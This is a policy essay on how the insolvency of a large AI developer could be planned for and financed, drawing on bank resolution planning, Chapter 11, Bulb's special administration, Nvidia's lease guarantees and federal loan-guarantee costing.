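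A bank's resolution plan, or living will, starts with its critical functions, such as processing payments for other banks. For each one, the bank lists the legal entities involved. A payment system might belong to one subsidiary, run on another's computers and depend on a third's staff, so closing any of them could stop it. The bank then estimates how much cash and capital each entity would need until the resolution was complete. It names the employees it must keep, and it rewrites supplier contracts so that suppliers cannot end them merely because the parent company has failed. Finally, it lists the businesses it could sell and describes how it would close the rest.

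Most of the largest American banks plan to put only the parent company into bankruptcy. The parent's bondholders would take the losses, and the subsidiaries would keep operating. An AI developer could not easily copy this because it has few bondholders. Its largest creditors would be the suppliers of the computing it needs to keep operating.

The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and closes failed banks, review these plans. If a bank does not fix a serious flaw in its plan, they can make it hold more capital, restrict its growth and eventually order it to sell businesses. They also test whether banks can carry out their plans. In 2024 they checked whether each of the eight largest banks could unwind its derivatives under conditions that differed from those in its plan, and found weaknesses at four.

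Regulators disagree about how much of this is useful. The OCC, which supervises national banks, has complained that the process began as planning, then grew to include capabilities, and then "assurance" that the capabilities work. In May 2026 the other two agencies reported no shortcomings in the latest plans from eight domestic and 56 foreign banking groups, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). They left the eight domestic banks to examine their own capabilities, as Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* notes.

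In June the FDIC proposed cutting back its requirement that insured banks submit separate plans, which it had expanded after the bank failures of 2023, according to Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026). The current rule makes large banks write detailed accounts of hypothetical failures, strategies and obstacles, the law firm KJK explains. The FDIC would instead ask mainly for operational facts. It would also stop testing capabilities and judging whether a plan is credible, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*. National Mortgage News' *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* reports that the number of banks covered would fall from 48 to 32.

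The FDIC's argument about the hypothetical accounts has some merit. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but in March 2023 they instead arranged a sale to UBS with public guarantees. Lists of accounts, contracts and key staff are useful whichever route officials choose. Dropping the tests would be a worse idea for AI developers than for banks, because the FDIC has experience closing hundreds of banks and nobody has yet closed a large AI developer.

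### The same plan for an AI developer

A developer's plan would have to list the hospitals, banks and public agencies that depend on its models and how long each could manage without them. British regulators already require banks to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the maximum disruption that the service could tolerate. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that measuring only the length of an outage is inadequate for AI, because a model can keep answering while its answers get worse. An insolvent developer could deliberately lower quality by moving customers to a smaller, cheaper model. The plan would therefore need to set a minimum quality as well as a maximum interruption, perhaps by fixing the model version that hospitals receive.

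*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) lists nine computing contracts worth roughly $800 billion, with different exit terms. Anthropic cannot leave its Amazon or Google contracts unless the supplier commits a serious breach. From early 2027, either side can end the SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI, which sells a competing model, could withdraw computing when Anthropic most needed it.

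Some of the chips belong to other companies. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, the financing company would want its chips back.

Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use took most of the rest. An insolvent developer could therefore stop training and keep its customers' services running for about a quarter of its usual computing bill. But Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool, so someone would have to work out beforehand which computing contracts to keep.

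Guarding the model weights also costs money. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' safety policies commit them to protecting the weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves. During an insolvency, employees with access may leave, copies sit on unpaid suppliers' servers, and potential buyers want to inspect the model. A plan could list every copy, require two people to approve any transfer, and let bidders test the model without downloading it.

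Security engineers, misuse monitors and safety testers would need a reason to stay at a failed developer. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, which are worth little or nothing after a bankruptcy filing, so the plan would have to set aside cash for these employees. US bankruptcy law restricts retention bonuses for executives but leaves more room for bonuses to other employees, which would help keep these staff. The plan would also have to name someone to report incidents to regulators.

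The last part of the plan is a route to sale or closure. If no suitable buyer exists for a dangerous model, the safest course might be to delete it, but creditors would object to destroying an asset they could sell, a problem that does not arise with banks. Officials would need legal authority to overrule the creditors, and probably money to compensate them.

Supervisors could test these plans with a drill. They might give the developer 48 hours to produce a 13-week cash forecast, a list of every copy of its model weights and a schedule of the contracts that serve essential users. Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends similar exercises for AI crises in general, along with emergency powers that take effect under conditions set in advance.

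### What ordinary bankruptcy would do

When a company files under Chapter 11, everything it owns becomes part of a bankruptcy estate for the benefit of its creditors. Lawyers expect disputes over what an AI company owns, because its products often combine its own code with licensed data and other companies' models. Courts have had virtually no cases to guide them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026). Even the best-known case, the collapse of the software company Builder.ai, was mainly about alleged fraud.

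*AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, focuses on companies that build on someone else's model and deliberately excludes those that develop and serve their own. OpenAI or Anthropic would have a clearer claim to its main model than a company that builds on someone else's, but it would still depend on licensed data and rented chips.

If a developer filed for bankruptcy, the stay on creditors would generally prevent a cloud company from cutting off service over unpaid bills from before the filing, but the cloud company could demand payment for computing used afterward. The stay does not stop regulators from enforcing safety laws, and a company in bankruptcy must still obey state law, so the developer would still have to report incidents.

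New lenders can finance the company during the case. To attract them, the court can rank their loans ahead of older debts and give them collateral. Chafetz and colleagues expect some AI companies to struggle to get these loans because lenders will not know whether the company owns the assets it offers as collateral. A large developer's best collateral may be its customers' payments, which last only as long as the customers stay.

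In bankruptcy, the company can drop, or reject, even non-cancellable contracts. Reuters reported in September that about 80% of at least $518 billion in planned Anthropic spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If Anthropic rejected such a contract, the supplier might recover only part of what it was owed. The company can also usually postpone rent on equipment leases for the first 60 days.

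Rejection can also harm customers. A hospital that uses a model over the internet has no copy of it, so if the developer rejected the hospital's contract, the hospital would have a claim for damages but no working software. A bankruptcy judge can take public harm into account, but the process exists mainly to preserve value for creditors.

Keeping a contract can also be difficult. Courts have held that a bankrupt company may not transfer a non-exclusive intellectual property licence without the owner's consent, and in some parts of the country it cannot even keep the licence without it. Morgan Lewis lists the Third and Ninth Circuits among the courts that apply this stricter rule. These circuits cover Delaware, where large developers are incorporated, and California, where they have their headquarters, so a developer would probably struggle to avoid it.

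### Selling the weights and data

A bankruptcy court can approve a sale "free and clear", so the buyer does not take on the seller's old debts. But Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* warns that the buyer could face new claims for continuing to use a model if the developer trained it on copyrighted work without permission. Courts have not decided whether a model remains lawful to use after the licences for its training data end.

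A failed developer's old emails, chat records and engineering notes may be valuable to other developers as training data, but they also contain personal information and legal advice. If selling personal data would break the company's privacy policy, the court may bring in a privacy ombudsman, who reports on the risks but cannot veto the sale.

A foreign buyer would face a security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that can examine acquisitions of American companies, including bankrupt ones. A full review can take about three months, and the president can block the deal. When the Chinese company Wanxiang bought the bankrupt battery maker A123 Systems in 2013, A123's military business went to an American buyer. A general-purpose model is harder to divide, since a hospital and an intelligence agency may both use the same weights.

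Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that some AI assets may be impossible to transfer without consent or regulatory clearance. Delay is expensive because a model loses much of its value within months, when a better one appears. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) makes this point and proposes turning failed developers into national laboratories, a form of permanent public ownership. A temporary procedure could also keep the services running while officials look for a buyer.

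### Special administration and Bulb

British law has a procedure called special administration for companies whose service must not stop. A court appoints an administrator whose first duty is to keep the service going, even if creditors would prefer a quick closure. Parliament created the version for energy suppliers in 2011, and the government first used it in 2021, for Bulb.

The energy supplier Bulb served about 1.5 million homes. In 2021 wholesale gas prices rose far above what a national price cap allowed it to charge. The energy regulator had moved customers of many smaller failed suppliers to competitors, but Bulb was too large for this to be practical. It entered special administration in November 2021, and the government lent the administrators money to buy energy. They bought it at short-term prices rather than fixing prices in advance, which exposed taxpayers to further increases.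 Bulb's customers kept their gas and electricity throughout and were transferred to Octopus Energy in December 2022.

In November 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, put the expected cost at £6.5 billion. The following March the National Audit Office counted about £3 billion of public funding and expected most of it to be returned. Octopus repaid nearly £3 billion in 2024. The low final cost was partly luck, since falling energy prices were a large part of the reason for it. The law also allows recoupment, the recovery of any shortfall through a charge on the industry.

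An AI version would give American officials an administrator with a legal duty to essential users, which Chapter 11 lacks. But it would be harder to run, because a hospital has to check a replacement model before relying on it, while gas from one supplier works just as well as gas from another. The administrator would also need to negotiate with a handful of computing suppliers, some of them competitors. Buying computing at short notice would repeat Bulb's problem, because short-term capacity typically costs more, according to Anthropic's prospectus.

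### Federal powers that already exist

The Federal Reserve can lend to companies outside banking in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the Treasury secretary agrees. Since 2010 it has had to lend through a broad programme, which under its own rules must have at least five eligible borrowers. It cannot lend to an insolvent borrower or design a programme to save one company from bankruptcy. It could therefore set up a programme for solvent data-centre companies after an AI crash, but it could not pay to keep a bankrupt developer's models running.

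Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act comes much closer to what a developer would need. It lets the FDIC take over a failing financial company, remove its management, make shareholders and creditors bear losses, and move essential operations into a temporary "bridge" company. Normally, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must each recommend the takeover by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary then decides after consulting the president.

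The money comes from an Orderly Liquidation Fund, which is empty until the FDIC borrows from the Treasury. The FDIC can borrow up to 10% of the failed company's total assets in the first 30 days, and later up to 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. If selling the company does not repay the loan, large financial companies cover the rest. Title II does not fit AI developers because it covers only financial companies. It identifies them with much the same 85% test that prevents officials from designating a developer as systemically important. Congress could copy the procedure, but it would have to decide who repays the fund, since banks would object to paying for a failed AI developer.

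The Defense Production Act lets the president support industries that national defence needs, through loans, guarantees and purchase commitments. These tools suit a chip factory or a power plant better than an insolvent software company. The president may use the guarantees mainly to prevent a bankruptcy only if he certifies to Congress that the failure would directly and substantially harm defence production. A developer whose models the military relies on might meet this test. A loan under the Act also requires a reasonable prospect of repayment, and most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

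The president can also use the Act to make suppliers fill defence orders first. This could secure computing for a military system, though someone would still have to pay for it. Using the power for hospitals would be harder to justify, so civilian users would have to rely on the bankruptcy court and any private money it could attract.

### What AI laws require

Three states have enacted laws requiring safety frameworks for the most advanced models, according to ARI (2026), an American AI policy group. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework, describe how they protect unreleased weights and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a similar framework and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Neither law requires a plan for financial failure. It is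 unconfirmed whether Illinois's law does.

California's law also might not bind a company that buys a bankrupt developer's model. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so a company that only bought the weights could escape the duties that applied to the seller.

The EU's AI Act does not require developers of even the most capable models to plan for insolvency. The closest rule is in the accompanying Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the people who manage their models' risks enough money, staff and computing power. But that commitment does little good once the company runs out of cash. The simplest reform would be to add a funded closure plan to the safety frameworks that developers already have to write.

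### Thirty days after a missed payment

Suppose a developer's revenue stops growing just as its computing bills rise. It takes in $100 million a day. Each day it spends $15 million on computing to serve customers, $165 million on computing for training and research, and $5 million on security, safety and essential operations staff. This hypothetical company's revenue and serving costs are close to Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, and its total computing bill is close to what Anthropic owes over the coming year.

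| Date | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 (day 0) | The developer misses a $2 billion chip-lease payment after investors refuse to buy more shares | The developer's board |
| 4 March (day 3) | The chips' owner gives it ten days to pay; other suppliers ask for cash in advance | Suppliers |
| 11 March (day 10) | The developer files under Chapter 11 before the deadline, because a court usually cannot revive a contract that has already ended | The board |
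| 12 March (day 11) | The court allows emergency borrowing and the payment of wages | The judge and the new lenders |
| 23 March (day 22) | The court considers a request to drop the training and research contracts | The judge, after hearing suppliers |
| 31 March (day 30) | The court considers longer-term financing and a timetable for a sale | The judge, after hearing creditors |

The dates are plausible for an urgent case, though the time a company has to pay varies by lease. Federal agencies could speak in court as customers or regulators, but no official in the table is responsible for protecting hospitals.

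This estimate assumes that the developer has no usable cash when it files. Essential services cost $20 million a day, or $400 million for the 20 days to 31 March. The rest of the bill depends on how long the developer must keep paying for training and research, and whether customers pay on time.

| Bridging money needed, 11 to 31 March | Training and research stop on filing | They stop on 23 March | They continue to 31 March |
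|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay nothing | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Customers pay half the usual amount | None | $1.4 billion | $2.7 billion |

Keeping the hospitals' software running is a small part of the cost. In the worst case, training and research account for $3.3 billion of the $3.7 billion. That case is somewhat pessimistic, because the developer could also postpone rent on leased equipment. Identifying the essential contracts beforehand, and getting suppliers to agree to release the developer quickly from the others, could reduce the money needed by far more than any saving on the services themselves.

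Private lenders might provide the whole sum if customers stayed. If the lenders refused, a public loan with the same priority over older debts could replace theirs. Another 90 days of essential services, long enough for a sale and perhaps a foreign-investment review, would add $1.8 billion even if no customer paid. Keeping the company solvent with all its contracts intact would cost about $31 billion a year if revenue stayed at its original level, and more if customers left. None of the bridging money would go towards the missed $2 billion payment, so the chips' owner would have to claim it alongside the other creditors.

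## Advance commitments by owners and investors

The bankrupt developer in that example needed up to $3.7 billion within 20 days, just when lenders would be least willing to supply it. Its owners or outside investors could have promised the money while the company was healthy. Private parties can make such promises in six main ways, most of them taken from banking.

### Six instruments

| Instrument | Who pays | Trigger | Limit | Weak point |
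|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent guarantee | The company that owns the developer | The developer misses a payment or its capital falls below a minimum | A stated sum, or everything the parent has | The parent may be in trouble at the same time |
| Callable capital | Shareholders, who must buy more shares | A demand from the board or a regulator | The amount each shareholder promised | Some shareholders can't or won't pay |
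| Convertible debt | Bondholders, whose bonds turn into shares | A financial ratio or share price falls below a set level | The face value of the bonds | It brings in no new cash |
| Loss-absorbing debt | Bondholders, who lose some or all of their claim | An official decides that the company is failing | The face value of the bonds | An official needs legal power to impose the loss |
| Capital insurance | An outside investor, such as a pension fund | Losses across the industry pass a threshold | The sum in a locked account | It pays nothing if one company fails alone |
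| Trust or surety bond | The developer in advance, or an insurer | The developer stops performing a named duty | The trust's balance or the bond's face value | It ties up cash, and insurers avoid weak companies |

Suppose a developer has assets of 100 and debts of 95, then loses 20, so its debts exceed its assets by 15. If shareholders pay in 20 of callable capital, its assets return to 100 and it has 20 in cash to spend on computing. If 20 of its debt converts to shares instead, its debts fall to 75 and it is solvent again, but it gains no cash. Conversion would help a developer that is short of cash mainly by ending the payments on the converted bonds.

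Callable capital provides cash in a crisis only if the investor is still obliged to pay. Nvidia has agreed to buy about $1.5 billion of new shares in SB Energy, which is developing a data-centre campus for OpenAI in Ohio. But Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*, notes that Nvidia has to buy them only if SB Energy raises at least $1.5 billion from new shares. Nvidia's money is therefore available only when other investors are willing to buy, whereas a backstop should provide money when they are not.

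Banks' convertible bonds typically convert when equity falls below 5.125% or 7% of risk-weighted assets. Few developers have assets that supervisors could weigh this way. A share price could serve as the trigger for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, which is private. Investors who feared conversion might also sell their shares, pushing the price down and triggering it. A cash test would fit a developer better, such as whether it has enough cash to cover six months of committed payments.

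Loss-absorbing debt depends on an official who can impose losses on creditors outside an ordinary bankruptcy. International standards require the largest banks to have equity and long-term debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets, so that officials can write down the debt to protect depositors. No American official has this power over an AI developer. The debt could still be useful if the developer had to keep the proceeds in Treasury bills, though most of the benefit would then come from the cash reserve.

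Anil Kashyap, Raghuram Rajan and Jeremy Stein proposed capital insurance in *Rethinking Capital Regulation* (2008). An investor such as a sovereign wealth fund would put, say, $10 billion of government bonds in a locked account for several years and receive the interest plus a premium from the bank. If losses across the banking industry passed a threshold, the bank would get the bonds. Otherwise the investor would get them back. The bank's own losses would not count toward the threshold, so it could not trigger a payment by taking bad risks.

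The proposal works less well for AI, because excluding one developer's losses leaves only a handful of others to count. The policy also pays out only when many companies are in trouble, which gives each one another reason to make the same bets as its rivals. A $10 billion policy with a 2% yearly chance of paying out in full would cost at least $200 million a year. Investors would want more, because they would lose the money during a crash.

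A trust is simpler. The developer gives cash to a trustee, who may spend it only on stated purposes, and the developer's creditors can't reach the money if the trust is properly drafted. A surety bond serves the same purpose without tying up as much cash. An insurer promises to pay a regulator a fixed sum if the developer fails to meet its obligations, then claims the money back from the developer. In the bankruptcy example, a trust of $2.2 billion, equal to only 22 days of the company's revenue, would pay for essential services for the first 20 days and the following 90. For continuity funding, a trust seems the best of the six options.

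### What American law demands of a bank's parent

Lawmakers and regulators have tried hardest to make owners pay in banking, where a holding company often owns one or more banks. *Loss Sharing Rules for Bank Holding Companies* (Bradley and Jones, 2007) traces the main rule to the 1960s, when the Federal Reserve began requiring any company buying a bank to be a "source of strength" for it. In 1987 the Fed extended the duty to companies that already owned banks. Two years later its vice chairman, Manuel Johnson, said that a parent should do "whatever it takes" to keep its banks adequately capitalised, even at the expense of the parent's own creditors.

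Bradley and Jones give the example of a bank that writes off $200 million of bad loans, leaving it with $9.8 billion in assets and $100 million less capital than it needs. Under the Fed's policy, the bank's parent might have to sell investments, take dividends from its healthy subsidiaries or issue new shares, with no upper limit on the amount of support.

Under a law Congress passed in 1991, a bank that falls below its capital requirement must submit a restoration plan, and its parent must guarantee that the bank will comply. The parent's liability is limited to the smaller of 5% of the bank's assets when it became undercapitalised and the amount the bank needs to meet the requirement. In the example, 5% is $490 million, so the parent owes only the $100 million shortfall. If the shortfall were $700 million, the parent would owe $490 million and the bank would have to find the other $210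 million. A parent can refuse to sign the guarantee, but regulators can then put harsher restrictions on the bank.

The Dodd-Frank Act wrote the source-of-strength duty into statute in 2010 but did not state how much a parent must pay. Regulators missed the 2012 deadline for detailed rules.

There is some evidence that parent companies help their troubled banks. Bradley and Jones cite a study by Adam Ashcraft (2004), who found that distressed banks were more likely to receive new capital, and recovered faster, if they belonged to a group with several banks than if they were independent. But a parent often has good commercial reasons to save a bank, so the study doesn't show how much of this help the rules produced.

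### When regulators could collect

The Fed's best-known attempt to enforce the duty failed. MCorp was a Texas holding company whose 25 banks were losing heavily on property and energy loans. In October 1988 the Fed began proceedings to make MCorp use all its available assets to recapitalise the banks. MCorp did not comply. In March 1989 three creditors began a bankruptcy case against it, and the regulator of national banks declared 20 of its banks insolvent.

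In *MCorp Financial, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (1990), Judge Davis wrote for the appeals court that the Fed had exceeded its authority. According to Bradley and Jones, the court thought that a parent that sent money to a failing bank would waste its assets and violate its duty to its shareholders. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that the lower courts had no jurisdiction to interrupt the Fed's proceedings (*MCorp Financial, Inc. v. Board of Governors*, 5th Cir. 1992), but it did not decide whether a parent had to pay. The Fed then dropped the case, saying that MCorp had put $17 million into its banks.

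While the case was under way, Congress strengthened regulators' claims by adding Section 365(o) to the Bankruptcy Code in 1990. Under this section, a company in Chapter 11 that has promised a federal bank regulator to maintain a bank's capital must make up any shortfall immediately, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for payment with the other creditors.

Two appeals court decisions show how much depends on the wording of the promise. In *In re Firstcorp* (1992), a savings-and-loan holding company had promised regulators that it would maintain its subsidiary's capital. The court held that the company could not reorganise under Chapter 11 without first making up the shortfall. It could liquidate instead, but the regulator's claim would still rank ahead of those of ordinary unsecured creditors. In *In re AmTrust Financial* (2012), the FDIC claimed more than $500 million from the parent of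 a failed Ohio bank. Regulators had ordered the parent's board to "ensure" that the bank met its capital targets. The FDIC lost because the court upheld a finding that this was not a promise to supply the capital.

Section 365(o) covers only promises about insured banks and savings institutions. If an AI developer's parent company made the same promise and then went bankrupt, the government would probably have an ordinary unsecured claim. Congress would have to extend the section to AI developers, and officials would need a signed promise that states an amount.

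### Double liability for shareholders

A law can also make every shareholder liable. From the 1860s to the 1930s, shareholders in a failed national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the par value of their shares. Many states had similar rules for their own banks. Congress began to abolish this double liability in 1933, after bank failures had left many small investors with bills for shares that were already worthless. Opponents of the source-of-strength duty later cited the abolition as an argument against that duty, and the Justice Department (1990) argued in the MCorp case that the abolition did not invalidate the Fed's rules.

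Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller (1992) found that receivers of failed national banks collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders. Liability can also make owners more careful before a failure. Richard Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) found that state banks under double liability took less risk in normal times, but not during widespread financial distress.

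*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, by Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter and colleagues, is more favourable to extra liability. They compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had only limited liability got into distress 29% more often than banks whose shareholders had extra liability. Comparing neighbours is a good way to allow for local economic conditions, so this is fairly strong evidence that extra liability can help even in a crisis. Both studies concern small banks with mostly local shareholders, who were easier to find and sue than the investors in a global AI company would be.

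### Rich parents and scattered investors

Google develops its models inside Alphabet, which had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of the third quarter, according to Horowitz. Because the main business and the AI work share a company, creditors of one can generally pursue the assets of the other. If Alphabet moved its AI work into a separate subsidiary, limited liability would protect the rest of the group unless Alphabet had guaranteed the subsidiary's debts. Alphabet's cash is also under some pressure, since its capital spending that quarter exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion.

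OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. Bank rules put the duty on whoever controls the bank, but the bodies that control these two companies are not the ones that could provide the money. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and its wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares, which would be worth little when the money was needed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of Anthropic's directors, has no large assets of its own. A source-of-strength rule copied from banking would therefore fall on two bodies that could not pay, and would probably miss large minority investors such as Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Google.

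To reach those investors, Congress would have to base double liability on the price at which the company first sold the shares, because par value at American technology companies is usually a tiny fraction of a cent. For the shares Anthropic sold at its stock-market debut, the liability would total $81.3 billion. If officials collected half, as receivers did from bank shareholders, they would get about $41 billion. But investors would have paid less for shares that carried this liability, so Anthropic would have raised less.

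### What Nvidia has guaranteed

The largest known guarantees for a developer come from Nvidia, a supplier. In its filing for the quarter ending 26 July 2026, Nvidia disclosed guarantees of up to $105 billion on leases for an OpenAI affiliate at SB Energy's Ohio campus. It had also guaranteed $3.5 billion of leases for companies that rent out AI computing. By November, its maximum exposure had risen to $118 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware).

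Nvidia had first considered guaranteeing $250 billion. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning when the plan became public. Nvidia then cut the commitment because investors worried about its exposure, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*.

Each guarantee generally starts only when one of the campus's nine buildings is ready and its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first to start in its fiscal year 2029, which begins on 31 January 2028, so it would owe nothing under the Ohio guarantees if OpenAI failed in 2027. Nvidia's exposure would rise as more buildings opened and fall as OpenAI paid rent over each 20-year lease. A guarantee can end early, for example if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's equipment almost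 exclusively. Nvidia said in November that it had not yet paid anything under any of its guarantees, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would generally pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and what the landlord recovered by finding a new tenant or selling the building, according to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026). For example, if the guaranteed value were $10 billion and the landlord recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion. Nvidia could also take over the lease.

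The money would not arrive quickly. According to Perera, who read the signed guarantee for the first building, a default notice is followed by a period in which the tenant can pay, then another in which Nvidia may pay but doesn't have to. Nvidia then has time to check the claim and choose a remedy. The lengths of both payment periods are redacted in the public copy.

The landlord might also be slow to enforce its rights, because OpenAI and SoftBank have invested in SB Energy. SB Energy has acknowledged that its directors may face conflicts of interest when dealing with a tenant that is a related party. If SB Energy sells the building, it can keep the right to Nvidia's payments, which would leave the new owner and its bank without that protection.

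### Why paying the landlord does not rescue the developer

The guarantee does not put new equity into OpenAI. In the earlier example, the developer was left with assets of 80 and debts of 95. Suppose it has no cash and 10 of the debt is overdue rent. The table compares a guarantor that pays the rent with an investor that buys new shares.

| | Before | A guarantor pays the landlord 10 | An investor buys 10 of new shares |
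|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Other assets | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Owed to the landlord | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Owed to the guarantor | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Other debts | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Equity | −15 | −15 | −5 |

The guarantee leaves the developer as insolvent as before because the developer has to repay the guarantor. OpenAI, for example, has agreed to reimburse Nvidia. If Nvidia gave up its claim, OpenAI's equity would rise by the amount of the payment, but OpenAI would still have no cash for electricity or staff.

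The guarantee helps OpenAI before a default, since SB Energy has told investors that its ability to finance the campus depends in significant part on Nvidia's support. After a default, the guarantee would reduce losses for the landlord and its lenders. The computers might keep running if Nvidia took over a lease, but Nvidia could lease the building to another tenant and has no duty to hospitals that use OpenAI's models. Broadcom's $29 billion guarantee for Anthropic's chips likewise protects the financing company's lenders. Neither guarantee would compensate people injured by a model.

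### When the guarantor is in trouble too

The clearest warning comes from First RepublicBank Corporation, a Texas banking group. In March 1988 the FDIC lent $1 billion to its two main banks, on condition that their sister banks guaranteed the loan. The lead bank became insolvent in July, and the FDIC demanded payment. Bradley and Jones report that all the remaining sister banks then failed. Other groups, including MCorp, refused to sign similar guarantees.

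Congress responded in 1989 by letting the FDIC charge a failed bank's losses to its sister banks without their consent. The first charge, for $5.3 million, was enforceable, but the sister bank could not pay it because it exceeded the bank's entire capital. The FDIC waived the charge instead of closing the bank, partly to protect the value of another asset in which it had an interest.

Nvidia is much stronger than those banks and could easily afford a failure limited to OpenAI. Its net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, so even the full $105 billion would be less than two quarters' profit. Other developers might also want the empty buildings.

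An industry-wide crash, by contrast, could use up the money meant to support the Ohio guarantees before they came into force. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of that quarter's $115.8 billion revenue from data centres. If those sales fell by 70%, its quarterly revenue would be about $40 billion. It has promised to buy $203 billion of components and manufacturing capacity in fiscal 2028, or about $51 billion a quarter, and its operating expenses are around $11 billion a quarter. It would therefore lose more than $20 billion in cash each quarter, and the $56.6 billion of cash and debt securities it had in July would last less than nine months.

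This calculation is pessimistic, since Nvidia could also borrow, collect what customers owe it and renegotiate with its suppliers. But some of its other assets would lose value in the same crash, including the nearly $50 billion that Fortune (2026) reports it has invested in frontier AI labs.

Coal mining shows the risk of accepting a company's own promise instead of cash. American states let large coal companies "self-bond", which means promising to restore mined land without setting aside money or buying a surety bond. These promises looked sound while coal prices were high, but three large self-bonded companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt within nine months of each other. When Alpha filed in August 2015, it had $411 million of self-bonds in Wyoming, and the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million.

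A regulator that accepted a guarantee from an AI supplier could require the supplier to deposit part of it in cash. The State of AI reports that Nvidia's earlier $3.5 billion of lease guarantees were backed by $712 million in escrow, or about 20%. The same share of the Ohio guarantees would be $21 billion. Nvidia could pay that out of one good quarter's profit, but raising it would be much harder after a crash had begun.

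## Public guarantees, share purchases and takeovers

If an industry-wide crash used up both developers' and suppliers' cash, the state might be the only payer left. It could promise in advance to keep a developer solvent by guaranteeing its loans, buying its shares, or drawing on a fund built up from charges on the industry. It could also plan to take over a failed developer, or only its assets, and leave the owners with nothing.

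### What a loan guarantee costs

When a US agency guarantees a loan, the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires it to estimate the guarantee's lifetime cost at the outset. The agency forecasts what it will pay lenders after defaults, subtracts expected recoveries and fees, and converts the result into today's money using Treasury interest rates. Congress normally has to provide only this net amount, not the face value of the loan.

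Suppose the government guarantees a five-year, $10 billion loan for an AI data centre. Officials put the chance of default at 20%, expect to recover 40% of the loan by selling the chips and the building, and charge an upfront fee of 5%. The expected loss is $10 billion × 20% × 60%, or $1.2 billion. Assuming any default would come after about three years and the Treasury rate is 4%, that loss is worth $1.07 billion today. Subtracting the $0.5 billion fee leaves a budget cost of $0.57 billion, less than 6% of the loan.

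| Budget cost of guaranteeing $10 billion | Recover 40% | Recover 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of default | $0.57 billion | $1.10 billion |
| 40% chance of default | $1.63 billion | $2.70 billion |

The bottom-right figure is nearly five times the top-left one, and the two assumptions are likely to prove wrong at the same time. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan for the next financial crisis by the policy group New Consensus, points out that chips are the collateral for many AI loans, so a wave of defaults would reduce what each lender recovers. The guarantee can also make a default more likely, because the extra borrowing Friar hoped for would leave the borrower with less equity to absorb losses.

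Another weakness of the official method is that it discounts at Treasury rates, which ignores the fact that the losses would come in a crash, when tax revenue is falling too. A private guarantor would charge extra for that risk. If it charged 5% of the loan each year, its fees over five years would be worth about $2.2 billion today, twice the government's expected loss. The Congressional Budget Office therefore includes this extra charge in the "fair-value" estimates it publishes for many federal credit programmes. For an AI guarantee, the fair-value estimate would be the better guide to what taxpayers were giving away.

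The Chrysler loan guarantees are the most successful American precedent. In 1979 Congress authorised $1.5 billion of guarantees on condition that Chrysler's workers, banks, suppliers and others contributed roughly $2 billion in concessions and new money. Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion and repaid it in 1983, seven years early. The company was already in trouble, so the other parties had good reason to make concessions. It would be harder to get them from Oracle or Nvidia years before an AI developer failed.

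### The Treasury's promise to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

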